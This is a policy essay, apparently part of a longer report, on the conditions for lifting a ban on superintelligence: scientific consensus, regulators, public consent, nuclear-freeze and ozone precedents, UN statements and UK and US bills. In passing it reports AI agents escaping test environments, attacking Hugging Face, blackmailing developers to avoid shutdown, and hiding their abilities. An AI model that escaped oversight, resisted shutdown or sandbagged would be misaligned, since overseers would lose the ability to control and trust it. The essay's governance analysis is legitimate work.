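
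The process is slow. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate, but it did not call human-caused warming unequivocal until 2021. Slow agreement gave governments an excuse to do nothing about climate change, whereas it would keep a superintelligence ban in force. That is the safer mistake if the danger is real, but it would mean forgoing large benefits if it isn't. Line-by-line approval would also give governments of countries with leading developers a chance to rewrite the crucial sentence.

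The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created by the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel assesses existing research in one report a year, plus shorter briefs when needed. Governments do not approve its findings, whereas they do approve the IPCC's summaries.

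The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has so far published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September. Neither would support lifting a ban. In the July report, the Panel (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A drafter could usefully borrow that definition to explain "controllably", because researchers can test separately whether people can direct, constrain and stop a system.

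The panel would still be an awkward judge, for several reasons:

- Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could report that scientists agree but couldn't recommend ending the ban.
- It may not consider military AI, which would leave out a superintelligence built by a defence ministry.
- The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027, while a ban might last for decades.
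- The United States does not accept its authority. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Euronews (2026) reported. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the American delegate said, according to Inquirer.

Developers would also question the panel's neutrality. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the other, Maria Ressa, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Other critics think the panel already puts too much weight on catastrophic risk. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the September brief blames the models for what they consider a company's failure of oversight. They note that, according to the brief itself, some experts find human extinction plausible and others dismiss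 it as highly unlikely. The panel's members describe their July report as a "broad consensus", which doesn't require anyone to endorse every point. That is reasonable for a report, but in a ruling on superintelligence, a member could decline to endorse the point on which the decision depends.

The third possible judge is a regulator who rules on a developer's safety case. A regulator can decide about one system, attach conditions and withdraw permission later, all without general agreement among scientists. But it can also go against expert opinion. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of the 11 outside experts it consulted had voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. A similar decision about superintelligence would break the Statement's first condition. No such regulator exists. According to the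 UN panel's July report, AI has no rigorous independent assessment like those for medicines and aircraft, so assurance depends largely on the goodwill of developers.

A ban could be lifted more safely if two bodies had to agree. An international panel could publish the problems that developers must solve before anyone may apply, such as reliably detecting a model that hides its abilities. A regulator would then judge each application, and could approve it only if the panel agreed that every listed problem had been solved. The list would also show developers what to work on.

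### Whose consent

Surveys are the cheapest way to measure public buy-in and the easiest to distort. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who might be persuaded by good evidence with those who would oppose it regardless. Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% support the present state of fast, unregulated development, but some of the other 95% may have had no opinion.

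Even if scientists agree to lift a ban, the public may refuse. In a 2023 British survey, 28% of the public thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, about three times the share that O'Donovan and colleagues found among researchers.

A referendum gives a clearer result than a poll and is harder for a government to ignore. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The no side won with 50.5% of the vote, and the plant never opened. If a few thousand voters in each province had switched sides, it would have opened with the consent of barely half the country, which is too little to count as strong buy-in. A superintelligence may also be impossible to switch off if voters later regret their choice, so a fair rule would require well over half of voters to approve lifting the ban.

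Legislatures can act faster and work out the details, but voters choose their representatives for many reasons besides AI, and companies can lobby them. Citizens' assemblies are better at informed judgement. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 randomly chosen people heard evidence over several weekends, and two thirds of voters then backed the change the assembly had favoured. An assembly on superintelligence could hear both the developers and their critics, but 99 people can't consent on behalf of a nation, so its best use is to inform a later vote by a legislature or the whole electorate.

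All four methods usually cover only one country, although the risk is global. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If only Americans and Chinese people voted, because their companies lead the field, most of the people at risk would have no say. One vote per country would give Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, the same weight as India, while one vote per person would give India and China together more than a third of the total. The European Union handles a similar imbalance by requiring, for most of its laws, the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A worldwide version of this rule would be fairer than any single national vote, but it is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government accepting it.

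### Can the conditions ever be met?

A reader of Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. The objection has some merit, because people mostly came to accept cars and telephones by using them, and a ban prevents people from coming to accept superintelligence in the same way.

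But at least one technology, gene splicing, has come close. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some of their experiments. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and settled on rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. When Harvard's plans for gene-splicing research alarmed the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the council halted the riskier work and asked a panel of residents to study it. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in 1977, so both scientists and a local public had consented within three years of the pause.

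Gene splicing was easier in one important way, because researchers could begin with a harmless version. The more serious objection to the Statement is that nobody can learn how a superintelligence behaves without building one. If so, the evidence needed to lift the ban would exist only after somebody had broken it.

Supporters have several answers. The French campaigner Siméon Campos argues, in a reply that Mowshowitz summarises, that people can prove a technology safe before they build it. Engineers can assess a reactor from its design before it is fuelled because they have a well-tested theory of how reactors behave. Nobody has such a theory for advanced AI. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. His standard is closer to the Statement, which asks for consensus rather than proof.

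Evidence could also come from weaker systems. Before training each new model, researchers could publicly predict how it will behave under pressure, then test whether they were right. A long run of correct predictions would be a good reason to trust the next one. The next one could still be wrong, because a superintelligence might do what no weaker system can. The UN panel raised this worry in September, leaving open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that understand them and can plan around them.

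This route also depends on what the ban lets researchers do. Dean Ball, the policy writer who objected to the Statement at its launch, said the phrase "until proven safe" concerned him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue. His worry is justified for some of the proposed laws. The British draft bill has no defence for work done to make AI safer, and the MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods. A ban that stopped scientists from studying capable models would make its own first condition almost impossible to meet. Bengio wants scientists to learn to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and that would be very hard to do without building some of them.

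Those who most fear superintelligence reply that if nobody can ever show it is safe, nobody should build it. This argument is strong if the likely alternative is extinction, but weaker for anyone who thinks the danger is small and expects superintelligence to cure diseases, since people would die waiting for a consensus that never came. Ball also fears the institution that would enforce the ban. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thinks the realistic choice is between building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible and creating a global body with essentially unchecked power. Mowshowitz denies that these are the only options. Dividing the power to lift a ban between a panel, a regulator and the public would meet part of Ball's objection, but it would not limit the inspectors' power.

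### Permanent, conditional and open-ended bans

Ball added that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement. He had assumed that its conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a permanent ban, the kind Ball says he could have ignored. But a later Congress and president could repeal it without consulting scientists, perhaps within weeks of news that China was ahead. A permanent ban in American law could therefore be easier to lift than a conditional ban written into a treaty. If the conditional ban were an ordinary law instead, Congress could repeal its conditions too.

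The MIRI draft treaty sets no end date for its halt. Its council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could stop the other from relaxing the limits too soon. But the two could agree to end the halt over everyone else's objections.

One advantage of a conditional ban is that it gives companies that want to build superintelligence a reason to pay for research into controlling it, since that research is their only legal route to building it. But it also gives them a reason to fund scientists who are likely to say the problem is solved. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research to cast doubt on the harms of smoking, and AI companies could use the same method to make control look more certain than it is. The people who judge the consensus would therefore need to know who had funded each study, and to give most weight to results that the companies' critics had been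 free to check.

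## Campaigning on an outcome before its terms are settled

Campaigners can work out the terms of a ban before seeking support, or win support for the outcome and leave the terms to negotiators. The organisers of the Global Call openly left the terms to negotiators when they declined to endorse any specific red line. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* left even more open. Opponents of nuclear weapons in the 1980s instead started with a demand that already resembled a treaty clause, and built one of the largest protest movements in American history around it.

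### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American defence analyst Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Each side would keep the weapons it had but make no new ones, so voters could understand the proposal without knowing how a warhead worked or which superpower was ahead.

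A complete freeze was also easier to check than a ceiling. If a treaty allows each side 1,000 missiles, an analyst who spots a new one on a satellite photograph has to work out whether it replaces an old one or brings the total to 1,001. Under a freeze, the first flight test of a new missile is a breach. American satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers, and seismometers could detect all but the smallest underground explosions.

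Production was harder to count. A factory can assemble warheads indoors, cruise missiles are small enough to hide in a lorry, and some aircraft can carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan said the proposed freeze would be "virtually impossible to verify" and would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up. He argued that an honest freeze would first require long negotiations over numbers and inspections. Supporters replied that a few hidden warheads would add little to arsenals that each held more than 20,000, and that any cheating large enough to matter would involve tests or deployments that satellites and seismometers could detect. The two sides could at least debate each activity separately.

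In autumn 1982 ten states held votes on the freeze, and nine approved it, with about 60% of all voters in favour. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149 in May 1983, after amending it so that the freeze would lapse if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. Three weeks later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. The House has 435 members, so at least 82 voted for both. The Senate rejected the freeze that October, and the superpowers never adopted it.

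The campaign's achievements were indirect. Reagan began saying in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and his government opened talks on long-range missiles that June. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty under which inspectors watched the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve, since Gorbachev's reforms and Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons also mattered. Congress suspended American nuclear testing in 1992, which gave the campaigners part of what they had wanted a decade earlier.

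The freeze's precise terms didn't stop politicians from voting for it and then funding the MX missile, but the terms let voters see the contradiction, because the MX was clearly a new nuclear weapon.

### Why campaigners leave the terms open

People who agree on a danger often disagree about what governments should do. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could both sign a sentence against superintelligence, but they would probably not agree on a new federal department to enforce it. When the Future of Life Institute did list measures, in September 2026, it asked for licences, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A free-market conservative who signed the original sentence could object to any of them.

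British experience suggests that a coalition can hold together behind a proposal that includes some detail. More than 70 MPs and peers, including the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's bill, which would send people to prison for life (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). It is unclear how many of them had studied the bill's clauses on precursor skills. A more general statement, which recognised superintelligence as a security threat and called for binding regulation, already had the support of 125 parliamentarians, but ControlAI had taken over a year to collect those names.

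Specific demands also go out of date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The comparison and the duration were both clear, but no leading laboratory paused. Models have since improved so much that the same wording would now cover every new frontier model. Similarly, a fixed limit on computing power may allow much stronger models within two years. A ban on uncontrollable AI, by contrast, would still make sense however far the technology advanced.

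Diplomats often agree on a principle first and set specific limits later. The convention that governments signed in 1985 to protect the ozone layer did not require them to cut any chemical. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and later amendments phased those gases out. If campaigners had insisted on a complete timetable in 1985, they might not have gotten a treaty.

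Climate diplomacy is a less encouraging example. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They took until 2010 to agree that this meant keeping warming below 2 °C. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992. The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted 13 years without an agreed definition.

The ozone negotiators had three advantages. A small number of companies made the gases, officials could measure the gases in tonnes, and the manufacturers could sell substitutes. A small number of companies also build frontier AI, but superintelligence has no comparable unit of measurement. As a substitute for it, the campaigner Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to build controllable AI tools that cure diseases and help with science. Companies that expect far larger profits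 from superintelligence may not accept that substitute.

### Words that opponents can accept

If nobody defines what is to be banned, each supporter will define it for themselves. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko recommended a Google DeepMind scale during a House of Lords debate on a moratorium in January 2026. The scale compares AI with human abilities at five levels, and at the highest a system outperforms every human. The draft of Sobel's bill does not compare AI with human abilities. In November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", a phrase that suggests a loss of control more than a level of ability. The three politicians share a worry, but no single clause would cover exactly what each described.

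A government that doesn't want a ban can also use the missing definition as a reason to wait. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an official answer in January that there was "ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". This was true but convenient, since a government that wanted a ban could have proposed a definition itself.

Companies can go further and sign such statements. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies kept building more capable models. This did not break their word, because they had promised only to treat the risk as a priority, and each company could point to its safety research. Members of Congress who voted for both the nuclear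 freeze and the MX missile had a much harder time defending their votes.

A ban on superintelligence with no further terms would have the same weakness. A company could truthfully report every year that it hadn't built a superintelligence, until it did. By contrast, campaigners for the nuclear freeze could have used a photograph of a new missile silo as evidence of a violation long before anyone fired a missile from it.

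### The record at the United Nations

The Global Call for AI Red Lines sought an international agreement by the end of 2026. By early December of that year, governments had not agreed on any red lines, but far more of them were using the campaign's language than a year earlier.

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries that develop AI or supply its components to agree on red lines. He also gave examples, which the Global Call's organisers had been careful not to turn into a fixed list. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Investigators could check for both, because each is an action a system has taken. On a literal reading, the agents that attacked Hugging Face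 in July had already crossed Türk's line. But a mediocre model can escape a careless test, and a much stronger one may stay inside a well-built test, so an escape is better evidence of weak controls than of excessive power.

The largest group of governments acted two weeks later. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, together with the president of the European Commission. More joined over the following days. They declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and made three requests:

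- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

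The wording is weaker than it first looks. The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the leaders promised to pass a law. They don't say what score a model must get or what happens if it fails. They also don't define the capability thresholds, and crossing one would lead to a meeting, whereas a red line would forbid crossing it.

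Even so, this is more than the leaders had committed to a year earlier, and the proposed institution is close to what the Global Call's organisers wanted. But the signatories fell short of even the organisers' modest goal for 2026, because they neither launched nor invited talks on a treaty.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India hadn't signed the statement when it came out, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. Without the United States and China, the signatories can't directly control most frontier developers. They have some leverage, which the leaders didn't threaten to use. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which advanced chipmakers depend on, and the European Union could close a very large market to models that hadn't passed a test.

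Aguirre records that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI on 22 September. The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. These requests are useful, but none would forbid a company to build anything.

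Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres set governments a one-year deadline in November. Even if they meet it, they will be nearly 11 months later than the Global Call's signatories wanted.

The campaign wasn't the only reason the language changed. The September leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, which suggests that the summer's incidents moved them at least as much as any petition. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had also asked for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight. The campaigners probably contributed by having simple wording and a list of supporters ready when governments started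 looking for something to say.

### From superintelligence to self-improvement

Some of the same campaigners have since moved towards a narrower demand. On 24 September, CeSIA and The Future Society, which helped organise the Global Call, joined AI Safety Connect in a new appeal, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, "until it can be done safely". They point out that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also want auditors, rather than companies, to decide what to test and investigate.

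This is a step towards a rule, because self-improvement takes place in known companies before anyone has built a superintelligence, and an inspector could in principle look for it. Anthropic's policy already contains a candidate threshold, but METR's estimate was too uncertain to settle whether the company had crossed it. A regulator that adopted that threshold now would immediately face a case it couldn't decide.

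The campaigners also disagree about what they are asking for. On 24 September Aguirre called for a halt to developing dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Four days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wrote for the same institute that companies should immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement. A halt to development could stop a company from training a model that is good at AI research, while a limit on use would let the company train the model but restrict how much of its research the model does. The leading companies already use AI in their research, so the choice between a halt and a limit would decide whether they had to stop current work or only slow it down.

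### The British bill misses its date

Sobel's bill never had government support. When peers called for an international moratorium in January, the junior technology minister Liz Lloyd answered that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Figueiredo reported that by September the government was instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Those measures could be easier to test for than the bill's definition of superintelligence, but ministers hadn't published them.

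MPs were due to debate Sobel's bill at its second reading on 13 November 2026. The House of Commons sat that day, but the bill isn't among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for second reading, so MPs had no chance to debate or vote on it. A sponsor can name a later date, but without the government's help the bill would again have to compete with other bills for a few hours on a Friday.

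Six days later Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, the first in the Commons according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). The debate could put pressure on ministers but couldn't change the law. Lake wanted the government to use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. Burnham has already called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker it, but he has yet to settle what he would propose. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

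### Four weeks left in Washington

The American bill has even less time. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. The Sanders–Casar bill would oblige the government to seek an international ban, the kind of arrangement Trump rejected a day before the bill was introduced. It has almost no chance of becoming law in this Congress, and if its sponsors reintroduce it in January, the president could still veto it.

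The bill's sponsors may have had a different short-term aim. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes Sanders as saying, six weeks before the midterm elections, that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". A bill can get candidates talking without passing, much as the freeze resolution did. But this bill also gives opponents specific wording to attack, and they have argued that its broad list of precursors would ban existing products.

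The US government has a non-binding accord with AI companies. A company that broke it might face bad publicity or lose the government's goodwill, but no court or regulator could enforce the accord. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI was binding, so the state's attorney general is in a stronger position than federal officials relying on the accord.

| Who | Language they adopted | Testable rule in force by early December 2026 |
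|---|---|---|
| UN human rights chief | International red lines on AI that is "too powerful" | None; his two examples are checkable, but he can't enforce them |
| Leaders' call of September | Human control, mandatory testing, capability thresholds | None; no pass mark, threshold or penalty |
| UN Secretary-General | Responsible pacing and a global framework | None |
| UK government | International cooperation on AI | None from the bill, which it opposes |
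| Sponsors of the US bill | A ban on superintelligence | None; the pause above 10^25 operations would be testable if it became law |
| US government and AI companies | A non-binding accord | None that a court could enforce |

Some testable rules exist, such as the European Union's extra duties for developers whose models are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But European legislators adopted that threshold through ordinary lawmaking, more than a year before the Global Call. So far, the appeals of 2025 have changed what leaders say much more than what developers must do. The ozone convention looked equally empty in its first year, but governments soon added numerical limits. The next year or two will show whether they add limits to their AI promises as quickly.

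### Jet engines in 1925

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who for years led AI research at Meta, thinks demands like these come much too early. In 2024 he compared the urgent search for ways to control superhuman AI to a campaign in 1925 to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at almost the speed of sound. Nobody could have made jet airliners safe before the turbojet was invented. Engineers learned to do that gradually, as they built and improved the aircraft.

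The comparison illustrates a real problem for anyone drafting a ban. Legislators who wanted to forbid jet airliners in 1925 would have had to guess which research would lead to them, and they might have restricted bigger propellers and missed the jet engine. The British draft's precursor skills could be similar guesses. LeCun also doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and understand the physical world poorly. The Astra models handled a simulated robot clumsily, which fits this view, but their success in theoretical physics fits it less well.

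In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, argues that governments should act now rather than wait for "another warning shot". Engineers could learn from aviation accidents because a crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. If a superintelligence escaped human control for good, nobody would be able to build an improved second version.

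In 1926, a year after LeCun's imaginary campaign, Congress passed a law under which officials licensed pilots and inspected aircraft. They regulated the aircraft that existed, and later officials extended the rules as faster ones arrived. This history supports testing and licensing today's models more than it supports either banning a future machine or having no rules at all. LeCun would probably accept rules for finished products, but he opposes regulating research, which a pause on large training runs would do.

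He has also accused the leading companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain rules that smaller and open-source rivals can't afford to meet. A ban on superintelligence seems a poor way to protect those companies, since it would stop them from building what they most want to build. But a temporary pause could help them, because it would leave their existing models on sale while preventing challengers from training anything better.

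### Would a ban help rivals?

Many opponents fear that a country which bans superintelligence will let another build it first. This objection is strongest against a ban in one country. A company that couldn't train a model in London could do so in California, and if both Britain and the United States stopped, Chinese developers could carry on. Sobel and Sanders answer that their governments would have to seek an international agreement, but their bills would restrict developers at home before one existed.

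Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, disputes that the winner would gain anything. Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that could strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should be able to agree in principle to prohibit it.

Whether they would keep the agreement depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose a government values sole possession of a controllable superintelligence at 100 points, a catastrophe at −1,000, and a world where everyone keeps the ban at zero. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, secretly building one is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Cheating is worth 45 points at the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey, and −450 at the 50% that the Harvard audience gave. The point values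 are invented, but they show how Browne and his opponents can reason correctly from different beliefs and reach opposite conclusions.

A government that takes the danger seriously may still race if it thinks its rival is breaking the ban. It would face much of the risk even if it kept the ban itself, and might prefer to have its own engineers in charge. Browne's agreement in principle could get the two governments to negotiate, but neither could safely rely on it without a way to check the other's data centres. Reagan made a similar demand of the freeze campaigners, and he got inspections four years later in a treaty that banned particular missiles by name.
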